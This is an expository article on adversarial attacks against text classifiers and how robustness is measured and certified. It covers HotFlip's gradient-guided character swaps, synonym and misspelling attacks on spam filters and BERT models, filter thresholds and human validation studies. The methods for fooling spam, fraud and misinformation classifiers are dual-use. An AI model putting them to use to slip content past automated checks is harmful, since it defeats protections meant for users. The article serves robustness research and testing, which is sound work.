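# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and the certification of robustness

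## Text classifiers and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might mark an email as spam or legitimate, a film review as positive or negative, or a news item as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. Engineers usually train it on thousands of texts labelled by people and judge it by its *clean accuracy*, the share of new, unaltered texts that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy does not measure how well the classifier handles altered texts. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, even though its correct label has not changed. A classifier is more robust the fewer such inputs exist for it.

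In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) produced an adversarial example by changing a single letter. They trained a neural network on AG's News, a research collection of news items in four classes. One item, about the hundredth birthday of the South African township of Soweto, ended with the words "in a mood of optimism". The network classified it as World with 57% confidence, but when "mood" was changed to "mooP", it classified the item as Sci/Tech with 95% confidence. Such edits hardly affect people's ability to classify the items. When crowd workers sorted original and altered items, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions.

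Robustness is most clearly needed when a classifier has adversaries. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, list spam filtering, fraud detection and intrusion detection among the fields where someone profits from every case the classifier misses, so a system can work well at launch and then get worse as adversaries learn to defeat it. But a classifier without adversaries still meets misspellings and unexpected synonyms, and Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, point out that such simple corruptions can change a prediction dramatically. Robustness is also of scientific interest. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, regard robustness to small rewordings as necessary, though not sufficient, for a model that truly understands language.

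### From text to label

A neural network computes with numbers, so a program first splits the text into *tokens*, which may be characters, whole words or pieces of words. Each token then becomes a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects one row of the table. That row is the token's *embedding*, the vector the model uses to represent it. A text of *m* tokens, with embeddings of length *d*, becomes a grid of *m* rows and *d* columns.

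Further layers turn the grid into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Write f_c(x) for the score of class *c* on text *x*, and *y* for the correct class. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_c(x), taken over all classes c other than y

The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The softmax converts the scores into percentages like those in the Soweto example. It raises the number e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results so that they add up to 100%. The *loss* measures how badly the model did on a text. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class.

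Suppose, as an invented example, that a classifier gives a World story scores of 2.0 for World, 1.5 for Sci/Tech, 0.5 for Business and −0.5 for Sports. The margin is 0.5, the probability of World is 52%, and the loss is 0.65. An edit that raises only the Sci/Tech score, to 3.0, lowers the margin to −1.0 and the probability of World to 25%, and raises the loss to 1.39. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed texts, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and edits the text to raise the loss until the label flips.

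### What the attacker may change and what the attacker can see

A tester begins by fixing the *perturbation set*, which contains all the altered versions of a text that the test allows. This limit is needed because an attacker who could rewrite a text at will could make any classifier change its label. That would not be a fault in the classifier, since a favourable review rewritten as a hostile one should get a new label.

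Jia and colleagues build their perturbation set word by word. For every position *i* in a text *x*, they list the admissible words S(x, i), which always include the original word. The perturbation set contains every text formed by taking one word from each list. Other researchers limit the *edit distance* (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. "Mood" is at distance 1 from both "mooP" and "moody". With a limit of *k* edits, the perturbation set contains every text within distance *k* of the original. Abad Rocamora and colleagues then count a classifier as robust on a text if the margin stays above zero for every text in the set.

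*Robust accuracy* is the share of test texts for which the classifier correctly labels every version in the perturbation set. The unaltered text is one of these versions, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is defined only for a particular perturbation set, and the same classifier may have high robust accuracy against one misspelling per text but very low robust accuracy against synonym substitutions throughout the text.

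NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attacks that alter the inputs of a trained model evasion attacks, and classifies them by what the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with a slight change in each input number. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be the scores or, in the *hard-label* case, only the label. NIST also describes gray-box attacks, which fall between the two. For instance, the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Black-box attacks are closest to what an outsider could do in practice, but testers also run white-box attacks to see how the system holds up against a worst-case adversary.

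Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label (Huq and Pervin, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*).

Studies of attacks often report the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack flips. Because this rate excludes texts the classifier already gets wrong, a classifier with a lower rate can still be less accurate under attack. Suppose classifier A labels 90 of 100 texts correctly and an attack flips 30 of them, a success rate of 33%. Classifier B labels 70 correctly and the attack flips 14, a rate of 20%. Under attack, A still labels 60 texts correctly, while B labels 56.

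### How text differs from images

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on image recognition, and the formulas still reflect that origin. Huq and Pervin define an adversarial example as an input x plus a small perturbation δ, where F(x + δ) ≠ y and the size of δ stays below some limit ε. This definition applies literally to a photograph, where an attacker can brighten every pixel by a fraction of a percent. NIST notes that pixel values form a continuous range, so gradient methods apply directly.

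Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no letter one percent of the way from "d" to "P", and adding a small δ to a word's embedding generally gives a vector that corresponds to no word. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, and the model's internal representation changes abruptly. In the character-based network of Ebrahimi and colleagues, misspelling "local" as "loral" moved the word's representation close to those of "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the five nearest words.

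Varying length is a further problem. The pixels of two photographs of the same size can be compared position by position, but inserting one letter into a text shifts every letter after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that a popular family of robustness proofs for images does not carry over to text because text is discrete and varies in length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the mathematics behind those proofs, likewise replaces the usual measures of distance with edit distance for language models.

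A small edit to a text can also change its meaning, and with it the correct label. A limit on the size of the change is therefore a poor proxy for an unchanged label in text, though it is a fair one in photographs, where a very faint change leaves the subject recognisable. In an example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the model's answer. Counting the changed letters does not identify such cases, since "now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" differ by one letter.

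Treating all similar words as the same word is a poor way to avoid the problem, because a chain of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its close neighbours, those neighbours to their own, and so on until the groups stopped growing. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible". Changes to text are also harder to hide than changes to images, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022), because an altered word or character is easier to see.

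### Too many versions to check

Robust accuracy can be measured directly by running every version of every test text through the classifier and counting the texts that it classifies correctly each time. This is slow but possible for the smallest perturbation sets. A text of 200 characters over an alphabet of 70 has 200 × 69 = 13,800 versions with exactly one replaced character, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues estimate that checking a long text over a large alphabet takes tens of thousands of runs of the model. With two replaced characters, the 200-character text has about 95 million versions.

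Word substitutions allow far more versions of a text, because every word may change at once and the choices multiply. Jia and colleagues allow each word up to eight neighbours, so a word has up to nine options including the original, and 33 words with nine options each give 9^33, or about 3 × 10^31, different texts. For the reviews in IMDB, a standard benchmark of film reviews, they counted a median of 10^31 allowed versions and a maximum of 10^271. Checking every version of a review at the median would take about 300 trillion years at a billion versions per second.

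Sampling does not fix the procedure. If one in a million versions of the median review fools the classifier, the perturbation set contains 10^25 adversarial examples, but a random sample of 1,000 versions would miss all of them 999 times out of 1,000.

### Spam filters, where the worst case was within reach

A tester does not have to enumerate every version of a text if there is a faster way to find the worst one. There was such a shortcut in the earliest work on attacks against text classifiers, which dealt with spam filters, many of them linear. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and marks the message as spam if the total is above some threshold. Each word contributes separately, so when all changes are equally difficult, an attacker with full knowledge of the filter makes the most effective ones first.

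Dalvi and colleagues set this up as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains. The adversary knows the filter completely and alters a message only if the gain from getting through outweighs the cost of the changes. They tested naive Bayes, a linear method that was then the usual choice for spam, on Ling-Spam, a research corpus with 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter designed to counter exactly these changes, which reduced the misses to 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. However, the spammer kept attacking the old filter, so the improvement is little evidence of how the new one would perform against other opponents.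 Jia and colleagues later made the same criticism, that the defence works against a fixed attacker who does not adapt to it.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected as unrealistic the assumption that the attacker knows everything about the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and learn whether the filter blocks them, so theirs is an early hard-label attack. For linear filters that use only the presence or absence of words, and when every change counts equally, they proved that their search always finds a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

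Such a guarantee also helps the defender. If the search ends at twelve changes, no message with fewer than six can pass, so the attack proves a degree of robustness. Without the guarantee, a failed search is only weak evidence of robustness. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes in the same experiments, for example, the search never started because it could not find a single word that tipped the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek attributed this to the narrow choice of edits they had given their attacker, and thought a less restricted attacker would probably have succeeded.

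The shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, because the effect of one word depends on the words around it. The two most effective single changes may not make the most effective pair, so a search that takes the most effective change first can miss an error. Jia and colleagues call finding the exact worst case intractable for models of this kind. Huq and Pervin trace attacks on neural networks to 2013, when Szegedy showed how easily image-recognition networks could be fooled, and to 2016, when Papernot extended the attack to text. Papernot's replacement words were so arbitrary that the sentences lost their meaning and grammar. When Huq and Pervin wrote, researchers still disagreed about why networks have this weakness, with some attributing it to too much non-linearity and others to too much linearity.

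### Two bounds on robust accuracy

An attack tests some of the versions of a text in its perturbation set. If the classifier mislabels one of them, the text is not robust, and anyone can check the error by running the classifier on that version. A failed attack does not show that the text is robust, because another search may find an error that the first one missed. The share of texts still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

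The lower bound needs an argument about all versions at once. A *certificate* is a proof that no text in a stated perturbation set changes the classifier's answer, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. Jia and colleagues obtain certificates by calculating a range that is sure to contain every outcome the perturbation set can produce. The range may also contain outcomes that no real version produces, so the proof can fail on a text that is in fact robust. For one perturbation set and one collection of test texts, the quantities line up:

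certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, and a proof method certifies 20 of the remaining 60, then robust accuracy on the test set is between 20% and 60%. The 10 misclassified texts and the 30 with adversarial examples are known not to be robust, and the 20 certified texts are known to be robust. The other 40 are undecided because the attack found no adversarial example and the proof method could not certify them. A tester who reports 60% counts these 40 as successes. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound and a tighter proof could raise the lower one without any change to the classifier.

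The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same perturbation set. If an attack may insert words but the certificates cover only substitutions, the attack can succeed on a certified text without contradicting its certificate.

Many defences have only an upper bound on their robustness, which is their accuracy under attack. NIST describes many of the advances in protecting machine-learning systems as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. The upper bound can be far above the lower bound, which is certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained a network on film reviews together with randomly reworded copies. On 1,000 test reviews, its accuracy under attack was 35.2% and its certified accuracy was 0.3%. They could not tell whether a stronger attack would have caused more errors or a tighter proof would have certified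 more reviews. When they trained a network of the same type specifically to make the proof succeed, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, which leaves eight reviews in a thousand undecided.

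## Deciding which changes preserve meaning

An attack exposes an error only if the altered text has the same correct label as the original. No program can check this with certainty, because a program that always assigned the correct label would be a perfect classifier. Testers instead generate changes that usually keep the label, filter out those that look wrong, and ask people to judge the remaining texts.

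A change to a text can preserve its meaning without preserving its correct label, and vice versa. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but can change its correct label. Conversely, moving a film's setting from Paris to Rome in a review changes the meaning but leaves the review just as favourable. Most attacks aim to preserve meaning in order to preserve the correct label. Some human studies test whether the meaning was preserved and others test whether the label was, so their results can look more contradictory than they are.

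*TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library of published attacks, divides an attack into four parts: a goal, such as causing any wrong label, a transformation that generates candidate texts, constraints that reject some of them, and a search method that chooses among the rest. The transformation and the constraints together define the perturbation set.

### Generating candidates

The smallest changes affect single characters. TextBugger, an attack from 2018, misspells the words that most affect the classifier's output. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists TextBugger's five kinds of misspelling: inserting a space into a word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a neighbouring letter on the keyboard, and substituting a look-alike, such as 0 for o. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) collects ten low-level changes, one of which turns "Adversarial attacks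 are harmless" into "Adversarial attacs rae harmless". Readers usually recover the intended words, so misspellings tend to keep the label, but a spelling checker can undo many of them. Sometimes the edit also produces a different word, as with "now" and "not". This risk is greater in Arabic, where changing a word's diacritics (vowel marks) can change its meaning completely. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) reports that inserting diacritics cut the accuracy of some models by 92%, but the small edit distance does not establish that readers still saw the same words.

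To replace whole words, a program can look up synonyms in a lexical database. WordNet groups words by shared sense, while HowNet describes each word by its sememes, the smallest units of meaning. But most words have several senses. WordNet lists "patch" as a synonym of "plot" because both can mean a piece of land, so a program that ignores context could change a film's "thin plot" to a "thin patch". In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack based on HowNet changed a question about people who "influenced" your life into one about people who "infected" it.

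Embeddings offer another source of near-synonyms, because words with similar uses get similar vectors. Ordinary embeddings are unsafe for this purpose, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Counter-fitting adjusts the finished vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A program then ranks the neighbours of a word by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

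The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, as Morris and colleagues show, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so setting a minimum cosine also sets a maximum distance. Raising the minimum from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the maximum distance between neighbours from 1 to about 0.45.

Even after counter-fitting, many neighbours are related words rather than synonyms. TextFooler, a widely used attack that uses these vectors, changed a description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It also changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably turns a complaint into praise. Other neighbours have the wrong grammatical form. For example, "a grating, emaciated flick" became "a grates, lanky flick".

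A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. A program can generate replacements by hiding a word and taking the model's most likely predictions. These fit the grammar and topic of the sentence but need not mean the same as the hidden word. In "this was a ___ film", "bad" is a good prediction even if the hidden word was "good". Wang and colleagues note that BERT does not separate synonyms from antonyms. They ran BERT-ATTACK, which uses BERT in this way, with 48 candidates per word and relied on synonym dictionaries and a cosine threshold to remove antonyms. Their finished benchmark still contains a review in which "far less funny" has become "far smaller funny".

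Attacks can also add text without changing the original words. Wang and colleagues appended random web addresses, or the phrase "and true is true", and treated the results as valid by definition. They did not do this when the model had to judge whether two questions were equivalent, because an addition might affect the answer. Inserting "not" would be even more likely to change the meaning. Deleting words is also risky. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, let their attack delete words and suspect that this produced many of the texts that judges later called nonsensical.

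Paraphrasing rewrites a whole sentence by applying fixed rules, by using a network trained to produce a given sentence structure, or by translating the sentence into another language and back. *destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025), for example, translates Bangla sentences into English and back. Paraphrases can read more naturally than word swaps, but a program may change a detail that the label depends on. In one pair of questions from the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the first originally asked whether a person can learn mixed martial arts at 26, and the second asked the same about 24. The paraphrase changed 26 to 24, so the two questions now seem to ask the same thing. The benchmark still labels them "not equivalent" and counts a model that answers "equivalent" as wrong.

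### Filters and their blind spots

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) distinguishes constraints that apply before a change from constraints on the distance between the altered text and the original. The most common check on a single swap is a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one. Many attacks also require the new word to be the same part of speech. This rule would prevent "grates" from replacing "grating", but it would allow "bad" to replace "good" because both are adjectives. It would also reject many swaps that attacks now make. Of 2,130 single-word substitutions that Fazla and colleagues analysed, only 43.8% left every part-of-speech tag in the text unchanged.

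A sentence encoder converts a whole text into one vector, and the filter requires a high cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts. This similarity matches human judgments of meaning imperfectly. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, has a correlation of 0.782 with human similarity ratings, and a BERT model tuned for the task reaches 0.865. The filter is less reliable on long texts, because replacing one word in a hundred may barely move the vector even if the correct label depends on that word.

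Filters based on language-model likelihood reject text that the model finds improbable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of *m* tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(token i | its context))

Lower values indicate more predictable text. Huq and Pervin describe an early genetic attack that used a language model in this way to remove words that did not fit. Such a filter would catch the sappy motorbike but not a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

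A cap on the share of changed words is simple to enforce. Wang and colleagues discard texts with more than 15% of their words changed, and Ahmed and colleagues limit word swaps to 20% of tokens. But *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers still chose the original label, though more changes did make readers more suspicious. In the same study, the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers reported them in 38.9%.

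Even a filter that judges nearly every candidate correctly can leave many invalid texts among the successful attacks. Suppose a program generates 1,000 candidates, of which 900 keep the original text's correct label and 100 change it. The filter passes all 900 valid candidates and 10 of the invalid ones, so about 99% of what it passes is valid. The classifier mislabels 1% of the valid texts, which gives 9 changed predictions. It also changes its prediction on 9 of the 10 invalid texts, but correctly, because their meaning has changed. Half of the 18 apparent successes are therefore invalid. This share grows as the classifier improves. If it mislabeled only 1 of the 900 valid texts, 9 of the 10 apparent successes would be invalid.

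A search that tries thousands of candidates has many chances to find one that the filter wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) tests for this weakness by attacking the filters themselves. Raising the threshold prevents some of these mistakes but also rejects changes that preserve meaning and would have exposed a real error in the classifier. Only human judgements can show how often a particular threshold leads to each kind of mistake.

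### What human judges found

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people still classified its altered texts correctly. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) later compared several attacks and found that most of them fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the original label.

Morris and colleagues tested GeneticAttack and TextFooler on film reviews, and TextFooler also on Yelp business reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they drew 100 successful attacks and collected ten ratings per text from crowd workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris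 and colleagues set.

They then used further ratings to adjust the filters. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new word from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9 based on ratings of word pairs, and set the minimum for the sentence encoder to 0.98 based on ratings of whole texts. They also rejected any change that introduced an error according to LanguageTool, and kept TextFooler's search method. The table gives the results against BERT classifiers. Workers did not rate the texts from SNLI and MNLI, which are collections of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

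| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The threshold on word pairs had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other filters, the attack's success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence-encoder threshold raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%. Loose filters had also distorted the comparison between attacks. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but with identical filters GeneticAttack's search found more errors, though it needed many more queries.

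The strict filters also block reasonable changes, so these drops in success rate do not measure how many of the original flips were invalid. In one printed example, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and the attack failed under the new filters. Some surviving texts may also have changed meaning, even though the average rating is above 4. The success rates after tightening are best read as how often this search succeeds when limited to very close synonyms.

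Wang and colleagues used human labels to decide which altered texts to include in AdvGLUE, a benchmark based on the tasks in GLUE, a standard test of language understanding. Crowd workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of 20 unaltered examples correctly. Five qualified workers then labelled each altered text, which entered the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the same label and it matched the original label. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

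Their own breakdown does not support a figure that high. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, word-level filtering removed 89.6% of the examples on average, but 61.5 of those percentage points were examples that failed to fool two other models, and another 16.0 were examples with too many changed words. Neither fault shows that a text is invalid. Only about 22% of the examples reached the annotators, who rejected just over half of them. Across the five tasks, annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw.

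That share depended strongly on the kind of change, as the filter rates for SST-2 imply:

| Attack | Source of the changes | Share that reached annotators | Share of those that annotators rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Misspellings | 13% | 22% |
| BERT-ATTACK | Masked language model | 21% | 52% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 25% | 63% |
| SememePSO | HowNet | 27% | 65% |

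Some unaltered texts would fail the same test. Qualified workers labelled 89.2% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of those sentences would get fewer than four correct labels out of five. On MNLI, where they labelled 80.4% correctly, about 25% would fail. Still, annotators disagreed far more about the altered texts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 for the qualified workers on SST-2 and averaged 0.26 on the altered sentences before filtering.

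Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this background error directly by including unaltered texts in their survey. They showed 378 people texts of up to 50 words from three sets of reviews, altered by nine word-level attacks. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts without knowing which were which. Participants gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. From the first figure, Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class, but the difference between the two figures shows that the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of that 28%.

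The average also combines very different results for different attacks. Readers gave the original label to 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use masked language models, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The figures were 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of GeneticAttack, neither significantly different from the figure for unaltered texts. This supports the 2018 claim that people still classify GeneticAttack's texts correctly. It is also compatible with the low meaning ratings that Morris and colleagues collected, because a reworded hostile review may lose much of what the reviewer meant and still be recognisably hostile.

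The 85.9% for TextFooler is harder to reconcile with the 63% of its texts that AdvGLUE's annotators rejected. The way Wang and colleagues selected texts probably explains part of the discrepancy. They sent annotators only texts that changed the answers of all three of their models, and a text whose correct label has changed will tend to change the answer of every good model. Selecting attacks that work on several models may therefore raise the share of invalid ones.

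More recent attacks have the same problem. The attack of Fazla and colleagues, which takes its replacements from a masked language model, has a success rate above 99% in automatic evaluation. Judges in a shared task found that only 7% of a sample of its texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. All the sampled texts came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted an adversarially trained classifier. On that dataset and classifier, the automatic scores were 0.84 out of 1 for meaning and 0.97 for character similarity, which did not reflect how many texts had lost their original meaning. The judges rated meaning, so some of the texts they rejected may have kept their correct label.

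Researchers still rely on such scores. *Q-FAKER* (2025) measures the quality of its altered texts by sentence-encoder similarity, perplexity and the increase in grammatical errors. Ahmed and colleagues describe their Bangla attacks as meaning-preserving and require a sentence similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold cannot be compared with the 0.98 used by Morris and colleagues, who worked with a different encoder and language. Each new combination of encoder and language needs its own human ratings before a threshold can be used as evidence of validity.

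### Whether readers may notice the change

Researchers disagree about whether an altered text that keeps its label but looks strange should count as a successful attack. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* requires that people do not easily notice the change. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) sets the same requirement for practical attacks and accepts visible errors only when the attack is meant to make a model more robust.

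Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing emails have to get past a classifier and then convince a person. If the attack replaces a politician's name with an invented one, or fills an email supposedly from a bank with odd vocabulary, the reader may dismiss the text, in which case the attacker gains nothing from fooling the classifier.

The opposing view is that the attacker's message only has to get through. *From Hero to Zéroe* regards synonym and paraphrase attacks as implausible for spam and social media, and studies misspellings and similar changes, many of them easy to see. Morris and colleagues mention people who download illegally distributed PDFs. These readers know that someone has altered the file and do not care as long as the content is intact, so a visible change does not hinder the attacker.

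The disagreement is mostly about who reads the text after the classifier and what that reader would object to. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use and the attacker, and ask researchers to state which system they have in mind. The choice of criteria has a large effect on the results. Their participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial texts, against 21.4% of the unaltered ones. If a successful attack must look untouched, at most 40% of those adversarial texts qualify, before anyone checks their labels. A tester concerned with ordinary typing errors has no attacker to consider and can ignore whether the text looks suspicious.

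### A protocol for the tester

Annotators should do the same task as the classifier, such as labeling a review positive or negative, but with the option to answer "cannot tell". They should see the altered text without the original, since a reader who has just seen the original may repeat its label. The tester should also include unaltered texts to measure how often annotators do not choose the existing label for those.

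To support a claim that the changes preserve meaning, the tester needs to show people both versions side by side and ask a separate question. Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", which is better than asking how similar the texts are. They found that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. If the attack must also go unnoticed, the tester can ask a different group whether each text is real or computer-altered.

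Testers can reasonably borrow Wang and colleagues' qualifying test and their rule that a text is valid only if at least four of five annotators choose the original label. Texts that split the annotators should count as invalid because an ambiguous text is poor evidence that the classifier is wrong. The tester should set this rule and all the filter thresholds before looking at the results.

Suppose a classifier labels 250 of 300 test texts correctly and an attack flips 200 of the 250. The raw success rate is 80%, and accuracy under attack is 50/300, or 17%. Annotators then accept 120 of the 200 flips as valid. The corrected success rate is 120/250, or 48%, and accuracy under attack becomes 130/300, or 43%. The share of flips that are valid, 120/200 or 60%, is not a success rate. Removing the 80 rejected cases from the test and reporting 120/170, or 71%, would also be wrong, because the classifier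 labelled those 80 original texts correctly and the attack has not produced a valid error on them.

The tester can use the unaltered texts to estimate how much of the rejection is due to the annotators. If only 90% of those texts pass the rule, and no invalid text does, then about 120/0.9 = 133 of the flips were actually valid and the success rate is 53%. When there are too many flips to judge, annotators can judge a random sample. A sample of 200 with 120 valid texts gives an estimated valid share of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The tester then multiplies this share by the raw success rate.

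The corrected rate can still understate what the attack can do. Most attacks stop at the first flip, so a longer search might have found a valid one for some of the 80 texts with invalid flips. The tester should therefore exclude the rejected versions, rerun the attack on those 80 texts, and send any new flips to the annotators. If 30 of the new flips are valid, the success rate rises to 150/250, or 60%, and accuracy under attack falls to 33%.

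## Finding a flip with the model's gradients

After deciding which changes to allow, a tester must find one that makes the classifier err. A tester who can read the model's parameters does not have to try the changes one by one. Running a text through the network (the forward pass) gives its loss, and working back through the same calculation (the backward pass) gives the gradient of the loss. From this one gradient, the tester can estimate how every possible swap would affect the loss.

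### A swap as a step in one-hot space

HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, represents a swap as a vector. If the attacker replaces token *a* at position *i* with token *b*, the one-hot vector at that position loses its 1 at *a* and gains a 1 at *b*. The change is therefore a vector v with −1 at *a*, +1 at *b* and zeros everywhere else. If the loss J were a straight-line function of the input, it would change by exactly the gradient times this vector. For a real network, this is an approximation:

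J(x + v) − J(x) ≈ ∇J · v = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a)

A one-hot vector selects a row of the embedding table, so the same estimate also has a form in embeddings. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position *i*, and e_a and e_b for the old and new embeddings:

estimated rise in loss = g · (e_b − e_a)

Suppose, as an invented example with embeddings of length 2, that the gradient is (0.5, −1.0) and the current word has the embedding (1.0, 2.0). Three candidates then get these scores:

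| Candidate | New minus old | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 |
| (0.8, 1.0) | (−0.2, −1.0) | −0.10 + 1.00 = 0.90 |
| (1.2, 2.2) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |

The attacker picks the second candidate without having run the model on any of them.

Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat an insertion as a series of replacements and add up the estimates for each one. They treat a deletion the same way, except that the letters shift to the left. A series of replacements corresponds to a longer vector than a single replacement does, so they divide the total for N replacements by the vector's length, √(2N), to make the operations comparable.

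One edit is often too few to flip the label, and each edit changes the gradient for the next. HotFlip therefore uses a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each text in the beam, applies high-scoring swaps, and keeps the best results. It scores a series of edits by adding the estimates for each edit, computed on the text just before that edit.

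With a beam of 10 and five edits, this takes about 10 × 5 = 50 forward and backward passes. Measuring the actual loss for every swap in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take about 10 × 5 × 200 × 70 = 700,000 queries.

### HotFlip on news and film reviews

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-based network of a kind common before BERT, using a tenth of AG News's 7,600 test items. The attack could edit up to 10% of an item's characters but could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, such as "now" into "not". It made the network misclassify more than 90% of the items with at least 90% confidence. When the wrong answer needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about eight in an item of 200.

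Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 items that the network had classified correctly, 150 from each class, and altered half of them so that the network erred. At least three crowd workers labelled each item, and their median accuracy was less than two percentage points lower on the altered items than on the unaltered ones.

The word-level version found far fewer errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied it to a sentiment classifier for film reviews. They required each new word to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old word and the same part of speech, and they left function words such as "the" unchanged. By changing one or two words, they obtained only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the correctly classified reviews. Some are convincing. One hostile reviewer conceded that the film had a "good" name, and changing "good" to "terrific" made the classifier call the review positive.

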